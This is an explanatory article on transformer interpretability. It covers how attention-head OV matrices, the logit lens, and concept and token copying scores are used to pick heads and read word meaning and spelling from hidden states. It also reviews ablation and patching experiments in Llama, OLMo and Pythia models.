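# Reading token and concept information from transformer hidden states with attention-head OV weights

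## What an attention head reads and writes

The language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are transformers, neural networks that turn text into long lists of numbers, pass those lists through a series of layers, and then predict the next piece of text. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations in between. One of its standing problems is working out what the intermediate lists of numbers encode, and the OV lens is a recent tool for this. It is a matrix that researchers build from the existing weights of selected attention heads, the model components that carry information from one place in the text to another. Multiplying an intermediate list by this matrix brings out one kind of information in it, such as a word's meaning or spelling. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) introduced the version for word meanings. The literature is still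 small, and the papers that build these lenses come from the same group at Northeastern University and its collaborators.

### Tokens, hidden states and the residual stream

A transformer receives text as tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of character strings. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into these tokens. Common words are usually single tokens, while rarer words are split into several. In Llama-2-7b, the open model from Meta on which the Northeastern group ran its main experiments, "cardinals" becomes "card" and "inals", and neither piece has much to do with the word's meaning.

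The model starts by looking up a vector for each token. In Llama-2-7b this vector is 4,096 numbers long, a length that papers write as *d*. Thirty-two layers follow. Each consists of an attention part, with 32 heads working in parallel, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes every position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Both compute something from it and add the result, so that after layer $\ell$ the vector at position $i$ is

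$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{0} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(a_i^{k} + f_i^{k}\right)$$

where $x_i^{0}$ is the vector the model looked up for the token, and $a_i^{k}$ and $f_i^{k}$ are the additions from the attention part and the MLP of layer $k$.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream, and most later work on attention heads uses their mathematics. A hidden state is the value of the stream at one position after one layer. A component "reads" from the stream by multiplying a hidden state by a matrix, and "writes" to it by adding a vector. A vector added at layer 3 is still in the sum at layer 20 unless some component in between has added its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads remove earlier additions in this way.

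A hidden state therefore holds several kinds of information at once. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) uses the word "boat" as an example. A model needs to represent that a boat floats and carries people, but also that the word is a singular English noun in lowercase, that it begins with "b", and that it rhymes with "coat". The same 4,096 numbers encode all of this, along with whatever the model has computed so far about the next word.

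### Where a head looks and what it moves

An attention head has four weight matrices, which work in two pairs. The query and key weights determine how much the head attends to each position. The head computes a query from the hidden state at the current position and a key from the hidden state at each position up to and including the current one. The better a key matches the query, the larger the attention weight on that position. The attention weights for each query are positive and add up to 1.

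The value and output weights determine what the head moves. The value matrix *V* has *m* rows and *d* columns, and in Llama-2-7b *m* is 128, which is the 4,096 dimensions shared out among 32 heads. It compresses each attended hidden state $x_j$ into 128 numbers. The head then averages these short vectors, using the attention weights $A_{ij}$, and the output matrix *O* (*d* rows, *m* columns) expands the average back to 4,096 numbers, which the head adds to the residual stream at position $i$. With the attention weights given, every one of these steps is linear, so *O* can move inside the sum:

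$$h_i = O\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,V x_j = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(OV)\,x_j$$

The product *OV* is the head's OV matrix. It fixes what the head would copy from any position, and the attention weights settle which positions it copies from and in what proportion. Elhage and colleagues justify studying the two apart with a thought experiment. Run the model once and record every attention weight. Then run it again with the recorded weights frozen in place: each head is now a fixed linear map from the hidden states it reads to the vector it writes. No model actually computes the OV matrix when it runs, since multiplying by *V* and then by *O* is far cheaper. The matrix exists for the analyst. (Papers that treat hidden states as rows, such as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, put the two factors in the opposite order.)

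In Llama-2-7b an OV matrix has some 16.8 million entries, yet its rank is at most 128. To see why, write $v_r$ for the rows of *V* and $o_r$ for the columns of *O*. Each row turns the hidden state into a single number, each column is a direction in the residual stream, and

$$OVx = \sum_{r=1}^{128} (v_r \cdot x)\,o_r$$

For any hidden state, the head can only write a linear combination of the same 128 directions. It also reads at most 128 directions. Changing $x$ in a direction orthogonal to all 128 rows of *V* does not change the output, and at least 3,968 independent directions have this property. A single head therefore passes on only a small part of what a hidden state contains.

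*V* and *O* alone determine what information a head writes from any one position it attends to. When a head attends to several positions, the query and key weights determine how much each contributes, so Feucht, Wallace and Bau's statement that *V* and *O* are solely responsible for whatever information a head writes holds only for one position at a time. The equations above also leave out normalization, which rescales each hidden state before a head reads it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) omit it too in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, following Elhage and colleagues. They do so because most of the operation folds into the neighbouring weights, leaving a scaling factor for each input that changes the size of a head's contribution.

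### The unembedding and the logit lens

After the last layer, the model normalizes the hidden state once more and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives one score, or logit, per token. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

Hidden states have the same length at every layer, so an analyst can apply this last step to earlier layers too. The blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) tried this on GPT-2 and named the method the logit lens. The method applies the final normalization and the unembedding to an intermediate vector to find which tokens score highest. In the 48-layer version of GPT-2, the top tokens in the middle layers were often wrong but sensible. After "GPT-3, an", the lens showed "enormous" and "massive". After "an aut", which the text continued with "oregressive",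 it showed "oreceptor" first and the right ending only in later layers.

These are all predictions of the next token because of how the model is trained. The vector at position $i$ starts out representing token $i$, but training rewards the model for predicting token $i+1$, and the unembedding turns that prediction into scores. At "inals", the logit lens will tend to return words that could follow "cardinals", and there is no particular reason to expect "bird" among them. In GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that after the first layer the readout already resembled the final output more than the input. The input token still often ranked in the hundreds or thousands in a vocabulary of about 50,000, far too low to appear in a list of top tokens but well above the bottom.

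The method works partly because each layer only adds to the stream, which tends to keep all layers in roughly the same coordinates. However, training never required intermediate hidden states to be decodable by the unembedding. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, gives this as the reason logit lens readouts can be poor in early layers, and it used only the last ten layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose et al., 2023) found that the logit lens failed to produce plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. It points to drift in how a model represents the same feature from one layer to the next. Even a clean readout can be incomplete, since information that the model relies on later may never appear as a top-ranked token, as *PatchLens* (2026) notes.

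### Induction heads

Copying is one of the best understood functions of attention heads. The classic example is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues discovered in two-layer transformers that had attention but no MLPs. Suppose a text contains the word "waxwing", split into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing", and later a second "w" appears. An induction head at the second "w" attends back to "ax" and raises the score of "ax" as the next token. Once "ax" has been added, the same head attends to "wing".

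This requires two heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends one step back at every position, so the hidden state at the first "ax" receives a record that the token before it was "w". In the later layer, the induction head computes its keys from these records. Its query at the second "w" matches keys at positions that follow a "w", and the best match is "ax". The OV matrix then takes the hidden state at "ax" and writes a vector that favours the token "ax". If the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to the first position in the text and adds almost nothing.

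Induction heads worked even on random tokens repeated in the same order, so the mechanism does not depend on the text making sense. Elhage and colleagues also looked for copying in the weights themselves. They multiplied the input vectors of all tokens, a head's OV matrix and the unembedding to get a table of how much attending to each token raises or lowers every token's score. In a copying head, tokens should mostly raise their own scores, which should give the table mainly positive eigenvalues. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model copied, as did all the induction heads in the two-layer model. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of copying but not proof, because a matrix can have them and still lower some tokens' own scores. They also mention heads in slightly larger models that copied a mixture of gender, number and tense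 from nearby words, which shows that a head can copy properties of a word without copying its token.

Feucht and colleagues call classic induction heads "token induction heads". They distinguish these from concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word or name. They identified the concept induction heads by intervening on each head in turn.

### Why meaning gathers at the last token of a word

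The tokenizer splits "cardinals" into "card" and "inals", and a head that copies the word's meaning has to read it from one of those two positions. In a model of this type, a position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions, so the hidden state at "card" can't include any information about "inals". At that point, the word could still turn out to be "cardboard". The hidden state at "inals" is the first that can combine information from both tokens.

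Experiments support this. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) artificially split single-token words ("cats" into "ca" and "ts") and checked whether the hidden state at the last piece came to resemble the intact word. To identify the current word rather than the next one, they used a version of the logit lens with the input embedding matrix in place of the unembedding. In Llama-2-7b, the closest match was the original word in more than 80% of cases at layer 15. The figure fell in later layers, possibly because the hidden state was starting to represent the next token. Words that consist of several tokens have no single input vector to compare with, so Kaplan and colleagues inserted the last token's hidden state into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. The model did so 64% of the time with hidden states from the best layers. It failed at every layer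 for about 23% of the words, so either the rule has exceptions or the test misses some words.

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) used activation patching to trace how a model combines the pieces of a split word. This method replaces one activation in a run of the model with the corresponding activation from another run and measures what changes. In one of their pairs, Llama-2-7b reassembles "poor" well from "po" and "or", but reassembles "error" badly from "err" and "or". The last piece is the same in both, so the difference must come from attention to the first. They moved the attention output at "or" in the second layer from the successful run into the failed one. Over about 6,400 such pairs, this single replacement closed 53% of the gap between the failed run and a proper representation of the successful word, compared with about 6% for the same operation on ordinary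 two-word phrases. The MLP in the same layer forms the word by combining this small attention signal with the vector of the last piece. Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour in twelve models from eight families. They could only test words that also exist as single tokens, which excludes "cardinals" itself.

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) found that as Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b combine the tokens of a multi-token word or name, the hidden state at its last position loses information about the individual tokens within the early layers. This suggests that the models handle a name like "Neil Young" as one item of vocabulary.

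A head that copies word meanings must therefore extract them from hidden states like the one at "inals", where the meaning is mixed with spelling, grammar and a developing prediction of the next word. The only weights between that hidden state and what the head writes are *V* and *O*. If the meaning comes through and most of the rest does not, the OV matrix is separating them. The matrix is fixed and fits any hidden state in the model, so a researcher can also apply it to hidden states the head would never have attended to and examine the output. Feucht, Wallace and Bau conclude that the weights both kinds of induction head learned for copying words can also be used to read words from hidden states. This requires no further training, only a reliable way to tell which of the model's 1,024 heads copy meanings and which copy tokens.

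## How the heads are chosen

An OV matrix comes without a label. Researchers call one sum of OV matrices a concept lens and another a token lens because of the tests they used to pick the heads. If a test picks out something other than what its name suggests, the name of the lens will be wrong too. The tests behind the concept lens and the token lens come from Feucht and colleagues. (The verbalization lens, a later version for models that also take images, depends on a test with written words in pictures.)

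Both tests use activation patching on one head at a time. The researchers take the head's output from a run with text to copy, insert it into a run without that text, and check whether the missing text becomes more likely.

### The concept copying score

The clean prompt begins with a string of random tokens and then a word that spans several tokens. After a line break, the same random tokens come again in the same order, followed by only the first token of the word. The corrupted prompt has the same second half, but fresh random tokens fill its first half. For "waxwing", the two prompts look like this, with a vertical bar for the line break:

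$$p_{clean} = x_1 x_2 \ldots x_n\ \text{w}\ \text{ax}\ \text{wing}\ \ |\ \ x_1 x_2 \ldots x_n\ \text{w}$$

$$p_{corrupt} = y_1 y_2 \ldots\ \ |\ \ x_1 x_2 \ldots x_n\ \text{w}$$

On the clean prompt, the model can predict "ax" by copying it from the first half. On the corrupted prompt, its only context is a stray "w", and "ax" is one of many possible continuations.

Feucht and colleagues run the clean prompt and record the head's output at the last random token of the second half, just before "w". They then run the corrupted prompt and, at that same position, replace the head's output with the recorded one. The rest of the run proceeds as usual. One position later, after "w", they read off the probability of "ax" and subtract the probability that the model gives "ax" on the corrupted prompt without any patching. The concept copying score of head $h$ in layer $l$ is the average of this difference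 over a set $C$ of words and names:

$$\text{ConceptCopying}(l,h) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\Big(P\big(c_2 \mid p_{corrupt},\, a^{(l,h)}_{clean}\big) - P\big(c_2 \mid p_{corrupt}\big)\Big)$$

Here $c_2$ is the word's second token, and $a^{(l,h)}_{clean}$ is the patched-in output.

Ranking heads by their effect on "ax" rather than "w" makes this a test for whole words. At the last random token, the model is about to predict "w". A token induction head at that position attends to the earlier "w" and writes a vector that favours "w", which doesn't help predict "ax" because the prompt already supplies "w". To make "ax" more likely, the head's output has to contain information about the rest of the word. According to Feucht and colleagues, a head that makes the next token more likely is doing some kind of copying, and one that also makes the token after that more likely is probably copying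 the entire word. They also measured the effect on "w", but left it out of the ranking because either kind of head could produce it.

A head might also raise "ax" by carrying a short list of upcoming tokens, without representing them as a word. To check this, Feucht and colleagues ran the same test on strings of random tokens and measured the effect on the second token of each string. Some heads raised that token, but in all four models the largest effect was at most a third of the largest effect for real names. They call this preliminary evidence that the heads copy meaningful units.

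The comparison does not show whether the heads carry meanings. A head that passed on only the identity of the word "waxwing", with nothing about birds or feathers, would score just as well, because the word's identity is enough to recover "ax". The argument that the heads carry meanings depends on how removing them or transplanting their outputs affects translation and synonym tasks.

### The token copying score

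The score for token induction heads uses the same pair of prompts, with a string of random tokens $r$ in place of the word. It also measures the first of these tokens instead of the second, so the effect appears at the very position where the patching happens:

$$\text{TokenCopying}(l,h) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\Big(P\big(r_1 \mid p_{corrupt},\, a^{(l,h)}_{clean}\big) - P\big(r_1 \mid p_{corrupt}\big)\Big)$$

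Random strings have no meaning as a unit, so a head can only help by copying the literal token. Feucht and colleagues made the strings by shuffling tokens from real documents, because drawing directly from the vocabulary would include tokens that a model rarely saw during training.

The sizes of the two scores are not comparable, because a concept copying score depends partly on attention heads in later layers, while in token copying the head's output can act on the prediction directly. For concept copying, the patched vector is at the last random token but the measurement is at "w", one position later, and only those later heads can carry information from one position to the other.

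### Which heads score highest

Feucht and colleagues calculated both scores for every head in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. These open models are similar in size but were trained on very different amounts of data, from 0.3 trillion tokens for Pythia to more than 15 trillion for Llama-3. As concepts they used 1,024 subjects from CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements such as "Paul Chambers plays bass". They left out ordinary multi-token words because their earlier work on token erasure suggested that models treat words and names alike. The concept lens therefore uses heads chosen on the subjects of factual statements, though people mostly want to apply it to common nouns such as "cardinals".

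The heads with the highest concept copying scores cluster in the early-to-middle layers. In OLMo-2-7b, for example, the top four are in layers 10, 10, 15 and 17 of 32. Token copying heads are more scattered and more often sit in late layers. Part of this difference comes from how the concept score works. A head in the last layer would score zero however well it copied whole words, because no later attention layer can move its output to the next position. Heads just below the last layer have only a few later layers that could do this, so they are also less likely to score highly. Low concept scores in late layers are therefore weak evidence that those layers lack heads that copy whole words.

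The two rankings have few heads in common near the top. Across all heads, the scores are negatively correlated in Llama-2-7b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b and uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b. Feucht and colleagues take this as evidence of two distinct roles. Still, every model has a few heads in the top 64 of both lists, and the shortest lists overlap more in OLMo-2 and Pythia than in the two Llama models. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of copying may not be fully separate in Pythia, which had by far the least training.

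In OLMo-2-7b, several of the top concept heads had high token copying scores at early training checkpoints, which suggests that they may have started out copying tokens and later moved on to words. The pattern is less clear in Pythia. A later experiment by the same group and collaborators also shows that strong token copying is not a precondition for concept heads. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model without giving it credit for any token an induction head could have predicted. The model was 66% worse than an ordinary one at repeating random strings, yet it still developed concept heads.

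### Where these heads attend

If concept heads copy whole words, they should attend to the last token of a word, where information about the word's meaning accumulates. Token induction heads should attend to the token they are about to copy. In an example from Feucht and colleagues, Llama-2-7b is copying a phrase that ends in "the windowpane" and has just reached "the". The top token heads attend to "window", and the top concept heads attend to "ane", the last token of the word.

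To measure this across all heads, they used prompts like the clean ones above, but ending at the last random token. The last-token matching score is the attention a head pays from there to the final token $c_m$ of the concept, and the next-token matching score is the attention it pays to $r_1$, the first token of a random string:

$$\text{LastTokenMatching}(l,h) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} A^{(l,h)}[x_n, c_m] \qquad \text{NextTokenMatching}(l,h) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} A^{(l,h)}[x_n, r_1]$$

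Feucht and colleagues calculate the attention values $A$ in these formulas by multiplying each raw attention weight by the norm of the value vector at that position, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. They do this to discount the attention that inactive heads place on the first token of a text.

In Llama-2-7b, token copying scores correlate with next-token matching at r = 0.63, and concept copying scores correlate with last-token matching at r = 0.44. These correlations and those in the other three models are significant at p < 0.001, but with about a thousand heads, a correlation of only 0.11 would be too, so the size of the correlations matters more. Attention to the next token accounts for about 40% of the variation in token copying scores, and attention to the last token for about 19% of the variation in concept copying scores (r²). Feucht and colleagues acknowledge that the scatterplots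 are noisy. Last-token scores are lower partly because attention can spread over several pieces of a word, for instance when "window" and "p" already look like the start of "windowpane".

Some heads copy both tokens and concepts. Head 11.2 (layer 11, head 2) has the third-highest token copying score in Llama-2-7b, but in the "windowpane" example it attends to "ane". Head 13.23 is a concept copying head with a next-token matching score of about 0.20. Feucht and colleagues suspect that heads like these copy the next "thing", whether it is a token or a word.

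Matching attention is a poor substitute for patching as a way to choose heads, though it takes much less compute. Sahin and colleagues took the ten heads with the highest next-token matching scores in each of their models and removed them one at a time by mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over many texts. Two of the ten heads in the ordinary model lowered the probability of the correct token, compared with six of the ten in the model with suppressed copying. These heads attended to the right place, but their output worked against copying the token there.

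Results from other models support this. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on next-token matching and on how much they raise the score of the token they should copy. It counted heads in the top 5% on both measures as induction heads. About 51 heads pass each threshold, but only seven pass both, compared with the two or three expected by chance. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces induction heads to the training examples that formed them, found that a probe based only on attention patterns performed worse than one that also included the value and output weights.

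An OV lens uses only what heads write, so the sum should exclude any head that attends to the right token but writes nothing useful. Attention scores can't identify such heads. Patching scores are more suitable because they measure the effect of what a head writes.

### How small the scores are

Head 14.1 has the highest concept copying score in Llama-2-7b, at 0.0011, meaning that patching this head raises the probability of the word's second token by 0.11 percentage points on average. The second-highest score is about a tenth of that. Feucht and colleagues set their chart's colour scale by the second-highest score because scaling it to head 14.1 would have made the other heads' scores hard to see.

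An average this small could come from a small effect on most names or a large effect on a few. A head would score 0.0011 over 1,024 names if it raised the probability of the right token by ten percentage points for 11 names and did nothing for the others. One such name would be enough for a tenth of that score.

Low numbers are to be expected because the test changes only one head at one position, while everything else in the run reflects a prompt with no word to copy. Later heads then have to carry the patched vector to the next position. If the model normally relies on many heads writing similar information at once, each head may have a tiny effect alone even though the group has a large one.

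The low scores are a bigger problem for deciding where the list should end. Feucht and colleagues got their clearest results with roughly the top 80 concept heads, so most heads on the list have measured effects ranging from a few thousandths of a percentage point or less up to about a hundredth. A lens that adds the heads' matrices together gives each of these the same weight as head 14.1's. The exact order far down the list probably depends on which names were in the sample, so it means little that one head makes the cut and the next one misses it.

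Head 14.1 also appears to do something other than copy concepts. In both Llama models, the top concept copying head is also, by a wide margin, the top function vector head. Function vector heads write information about which task a prompt calls for, such as "give the antonym", and their outputs can trigger the same task in a new prompt. Concept copying and function vector scores have only a weak positive correlation across all heads, and the two groups of heads behave differently when researchers transplant their outputs. If head 14.1 does both, its OV matrix contains whatever it needs for both functions.

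*France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026), a study of how language models handle repeated items in "or" phrases, used Feucht and colleagues' rankings to choose its induction heads in Llama-2-7b. It examined where those heads attend but did not retest the rankings.

### Choosing heads by what they write

Another way to rank heads is to examine the vector each one writes and see which token it favours. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) developed this approach for questions about long documents. They tested it on NoLiMa, a benchmark that hides one relevant sentence in a long text and asks a question that shares no wording with that sentence. A head might have to attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write a vector that favours "Yuki", the name of the person the question is about. Older methods count a head as a retrieval head when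 the token it attends to matches the token the model produces, so they miss almost all such cases. Under one of these methods, the top head's score fell from 0.97 on ordinary retrieval questions to 0.03 on NoLiMa.

In the notation used so far, the contribution of position $j$ to the score of the correct answer $y$ is

$$\phi_j = A_{ij}\; u_y \cdot (OV)\,x_j$$

where $u_y$ is the row of the unembedding for token $y$. A head gets a high value only if it attends to position $j$ and its OV matrix turns the hidden state there into a vector that points towards the answer. Gema and colleagues add up these values over the needle and subtract the amount that a stretch of the same length contributes on average elsewhere in the text. The subtraction removes heads that favour the answer regardless of what they attend to, for example because it is a common word. The final score is the average over all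 the steps at which the model produces a correct answer token.

The numbers in this example are invented but typical. A head puts only 8% of its attention on one token in a 12-token needle, yet that token adds 1.3 to the score of "Yuki". The whole needle adds 4.7. The other 2,988 positions add 58.3 in total, or about 0.23 per 12 tokens. Subtracting this from 4.7 gives the head a score of about 4.5 for this step.

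Gema and colleagues tested their ranking by disabling the top heads and measuring how well the model still answered 800 new questions. (They replaced each head's query with an average one, so that its attention no longer depended on the text. This differs from mean ablation as defined above, which replaces the output.) They graded answers by ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with the correct answer that runs from 0 to 1. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba:

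| Heads disabled in Qwen3-8B | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| None | 0.401 |
| 50 heads, token matching on NoLiMa | 0.337 |
| 50 heads, token matching on ordinary retrieval | 0.292 |
| 50 heads, same contrast but attention only | 0.148 |
| 50 heads, logit-contribution scoring | 0.000 |

Disabling randomly chosen heads never took the score below 0.358. The attention-only row is the most informative comparison, because it uses the same subtraction and leaves out only what the head writes. Including the OV matrix is more reliable overall. It also helped clearly on Qwen3-32B (0.077, against 0.346 for attention only) and on Gemma-3-12B, but made little difference on two other models. On Gemma-3-27B the attention-only ranking did better, and disabling its top 20 heads cut the score to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for logit-contribution scoring.

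One objection is that the test is circular, because the method picks heads that push up the correct answer, so removing them is bound to push it down. Gema and colleagues respond by disabling the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as heads that support the answer mainly from outside the needle. Performance stayed near its original level. This helps their case, but a head can also get a negative score by pushing the answer down when it attends to the needle, and nobody would expect removing such a head to hurt performance.

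Logit-contribution scoring evaluates the OV matrix itself, which is the part of the head that a lens uses. But it also requires the head's output to align with the unembedding, so a lens made from these heads would tend to give readable tokens partly because the researchers had selected for readability. The concept copying score has no such requirement, since later layers can transform the patched vector before it affects the prediction. Logit-contribution scoring also ignores anything that later layers do to a head's output. That simplification is more accurate near the end of the model, so the method may favour later heads than the concept copying score does.

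Gema and colleagues also ranked heads with activation patching, to check whether the late position of their heads was just a product of their formula. It was not, since the top ten heads by patching were also mostly in the upper layers of Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. However, the two methods shared only two of their top ten heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. Gema and colleagues therefore claim that their top 50 heads matter as a group, which they tested by disabling all 50 together, and do not claim that each head is important by itself. The same caution applies to Feucht and colleagues' concept heads, whose scores drop by a factor of ten between first and second place.

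## What the chosen heads carry

The copying scores don't show whether concept heads carry meanings or what the heads do as a group. Feucht and colleagues therefore tested whole groups of heads in two ways. They removed the top heads of each ranking to see which tasks the model could no longer do, and they moved the heads' outputs from one prompt to another to see what information the outputs carried.

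### Removing the heads

The removal experiments use a task called the vocabulary list. The prompt contains a numbered list of ten words, then a second list with counterparts for the first nine, and the model has to fill in the tenth. In the translation version, the first list is in a foreign language and the second in English, so "chiens" goes with "dogs". Other versions ask for synonyms, for antonyms ("messy" and "neat") or for the same English words with different capitalization. In two more versions, the second list repeats the first exactly, with English words in one version and strings of random tokens in the other.

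Each task has 1,024 prompts, and an answer counts as correct if its first token is right. For the tasks that change the word, Feucht and colleagues left out pairs that share a first token, since plain token copying would be enough to get those right. They then removed more and more of the top heads by mean ablation, using averages over 1,024 random documents. In Llama-2-7b, the two rankings gave very different results:

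| Task | Top concept heads removed | Top token heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into English | Falls | Holds up |
| Synonyms | Falls | Holds up |
| Antonyms | Falls | Holds up |
| Capitalization | Holds up | Holds up |
| Copying English words | Holds up | Holds up |
| Copying nonsense | Holds up | Fails |

Removing the concept heads impaired translation, while removing the token heads broke nonsense copying and left translation intact. The second result can't be explained by translation being harder than copying and so more easily disrupted by any damage to the model. English copying still works after either removal, which Feucht and colleagues take to mean that the model can copy a familiar word by either route. Removing both groups at once would test that directly.

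The idea of two routes comes from the psychology of reading. In the dual-route model, people either sound out a word from its letters or recognize it as a whole. Some people lose the first route after a brain injury, a condition called deep dyslexia. One patient, described in 1966, read "canary" as "parrot" and "college" as "school".

The other three models mostly follow the same pattern. In all four, removing concept heads hurts the meaning-based tasks much more than the surface-level ones. In Llama-3-8b, however, capitalization seems to depend on both kinds of head. In OLMo-2-7b, removing concept heads also lowers accuracy on nonsense strings, perhaps because its two groups overlap more. The clearest exception is Pythia-6.9b, where removing token heads also damages translation, synonyms and antonyms, while accuracy on English copying and capitalization stays relatively high. Feucht and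 colleagues say they have no good explanation for this, though they again point to Pythia's short training.

The concept heads might simply be heads for long words, since the copying score selected them on multi-token words and names. To check this, Feucht and colleagues repeated part of the experiment in Llama-2-7b with words of a fixed number of tokens, using 256 prompts per task. With single-token French words, removing the concept heads did less damage to translation, although it still affected translation and verbatim copying differently. This difference was clearer for words of two or three tokens. When a word is a single token, copying the token and copying the word are nearly the same thing, so the token heads may help with translation. The evidence that concept heads have a distinct function is therefore weakest for common words, which are usually single tokens.

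### Paraphrase instead of copying

Feucht and colleagues also had the models copy whole passages. They showed Llama-2-7b a long literary sentence twice and let it start on a third copy. The intact model reproduced the sentence word for word. With the top 32 token heads removed, it kept most of the sense but changed the wording: "my comments to his lines" became "my comments on his lines", "in many cases" became "many times", and "not without pleasure" disappeared. Llama-3-8b did something similar with a Python loop that collects every second item of a list, rewriting it as a list comprehension, which does the same operation in one line.

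Feucht and colleagues compare this to giving the model deep dyslexia. They removed 32 heads because that number brings out the effect without stopping the copying altogether. They give striking examples but don't report how often the rewritten text keeps its meaning. Of the four models, only Llama-3-8b produced code equivalent to the original. Pythia-6.9b started the literary sentence correctly but then drifted into writing that the comments were "in general, true". Its output stayed much closer to the original when Feucht and colleagues removed only 16 heads and supplied more of the opening.

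Without their top 32 token heads, the models also varied when they had to reproduce an entire vocabulary list. Llama-3-8b copied the words but left out the numbers, Llama-2-7b wrote sentences that used some of the words, and OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b copied none of the words. The paraphrases also don't prove that the concept heads are responsible for preserving the meaning, because 992 other heads were still running in Llama-2-7b and some of them may have contributed.

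### Moving a word's meaning to another prompt

Translation fails without the concept heads, but a head can be essential to translation without carrying the word. It may instead carry the instruction to translate, which the model also needs. When Feucht and colleagues removed the top function vector heads, accuracy also fell sharply on the tasks that token copying can't solve. Ablation therefore can't show which of the two a head carries.

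Transplanting the heads' outputs from one prompt to another can show what they carry. Feucht and colleagues did this with translation prompts from earlier work by Dumas and colleagues, each with five worked examples followed by a new word. In one example, the first prompt was for translating "niño", Spanish for "child", into Italian, and the second was for translating an unrelated Japanese word into Chinese. Feucht and colleagues recorded the outputs of the top *k* concept heads at the end of the Spanish-Italian prompt. They then ran the Japanese-Chinese prompt, replacing the same heads' outputs with the recorded ones for each new token the model generated. Llama-2-7b generated "孩子", Chinese for "child", combining the meaning of the word in the first prompt with the target language of the second.

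The effect was strongest at about *k* = 80. Feucht's (2026) talk slides, *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic*, give the success rate there as almost 40%, close to Llama-2-7b's ordinary accuracy in translating from Japanese to Chinese. The patch could hardly have done much better, because the model often fails to find the Chinese word even without it. The scoring was fairly lenient, since an answer counted if it contained an accepted translation or was part of one.

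The number 80 also comes from this experiment. In the ablation curves for Llama-2-7b, the gap between translation and nonsense copying is widest at roughly 80 heads. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* reuses this number for its lenses. The agreement between two different experiments is reassuring, but both rely on the same ranking of heads in the same model. Eighty heads are about 8% of the 1,024 in Llama-2-7b, and another model might need a different number.

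The transplant shows that the concept heads' vectors contain enough about a word for the model to express it in a language that the original prompt never mentioned. The heads don't carry a finished Italian word, because the answer would then have come out in Italian. Feucht and colleagues also suspect that a concept head writes the same vector for "waxwing" as for "свиристель", the Russian word for the same bird. The transplant doesn't quite show that. The heads could carry something specific to the Spanish word "niño", and the later layers, already set up to produce Chinese, might translate it and give the same answer. Ruling this out would require comparing the heads' outputs for the same word in different languages.

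### Heads that carry the task

Patching the function vector heads instead had the opposite effect, changing the language of the answer but not its meaning. When Feucht and colleagues moved these heads' outputs from French-English prompts into 128 German-Russian prompts, Llama-2-7b tended to translate the German word into English instead of Russian.

The contrast depends on the languages. Moving function vector heads' outputs from a Spanish-Italian prompt into a Japanese-Chinese one did not make the model answer in Italian. Feucht and colleagues tested concept heads on three combinations of languages in both Llama models. These heads worked least well from French-English into German-Russian, the combination where function vector heads did best. The strongest evidence for the two halves of the contrast therefore comes from different sets of prompts.

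Head 14.1 tops both rankings in Llama-2-7b. Patching the top heads of either kind therefore always moves its output, so any difference between the two results on the same prompts must come from the other heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) avoids this kind of overlap when comparing function vector heads with induction heads, by dropping from each list any head in the top 2% of the other. Removing function vector heads still did more damage to tasks that a model learns from examples in the prompt, while removing induction heads did more to reduce how much the model's predictions improve over a long text. Feucht and colleagues' concept lens has no such exclusion and includes head 14.1.

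Work from outside the Northeastern group supports the idea that models handle language separately from the rest of the translation task. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) studied how models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families translate whole sentences. They replaced the example translations in a prompt with either translations in assorted wrong languages or unrelated sentences in the right language. They then patched in head outputs from intact prompts to find which heads restored the correct answer in each case. In Gemma-3-12B, only 13% of the heads in the top 5% for either corruption were in the top 5% for both.

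Removing each of the two groups of heads from Gemma-3-12B caused different failures. When the model translated from English, removing the 1% of heads most important for the target language made it switch between languages mid-sentence. Removing the heads important for matching the meaning often made it repeat the source sentence or translate it badly. When it translated into English, it kept writing English whichever group was removed, presumably because English is its default.

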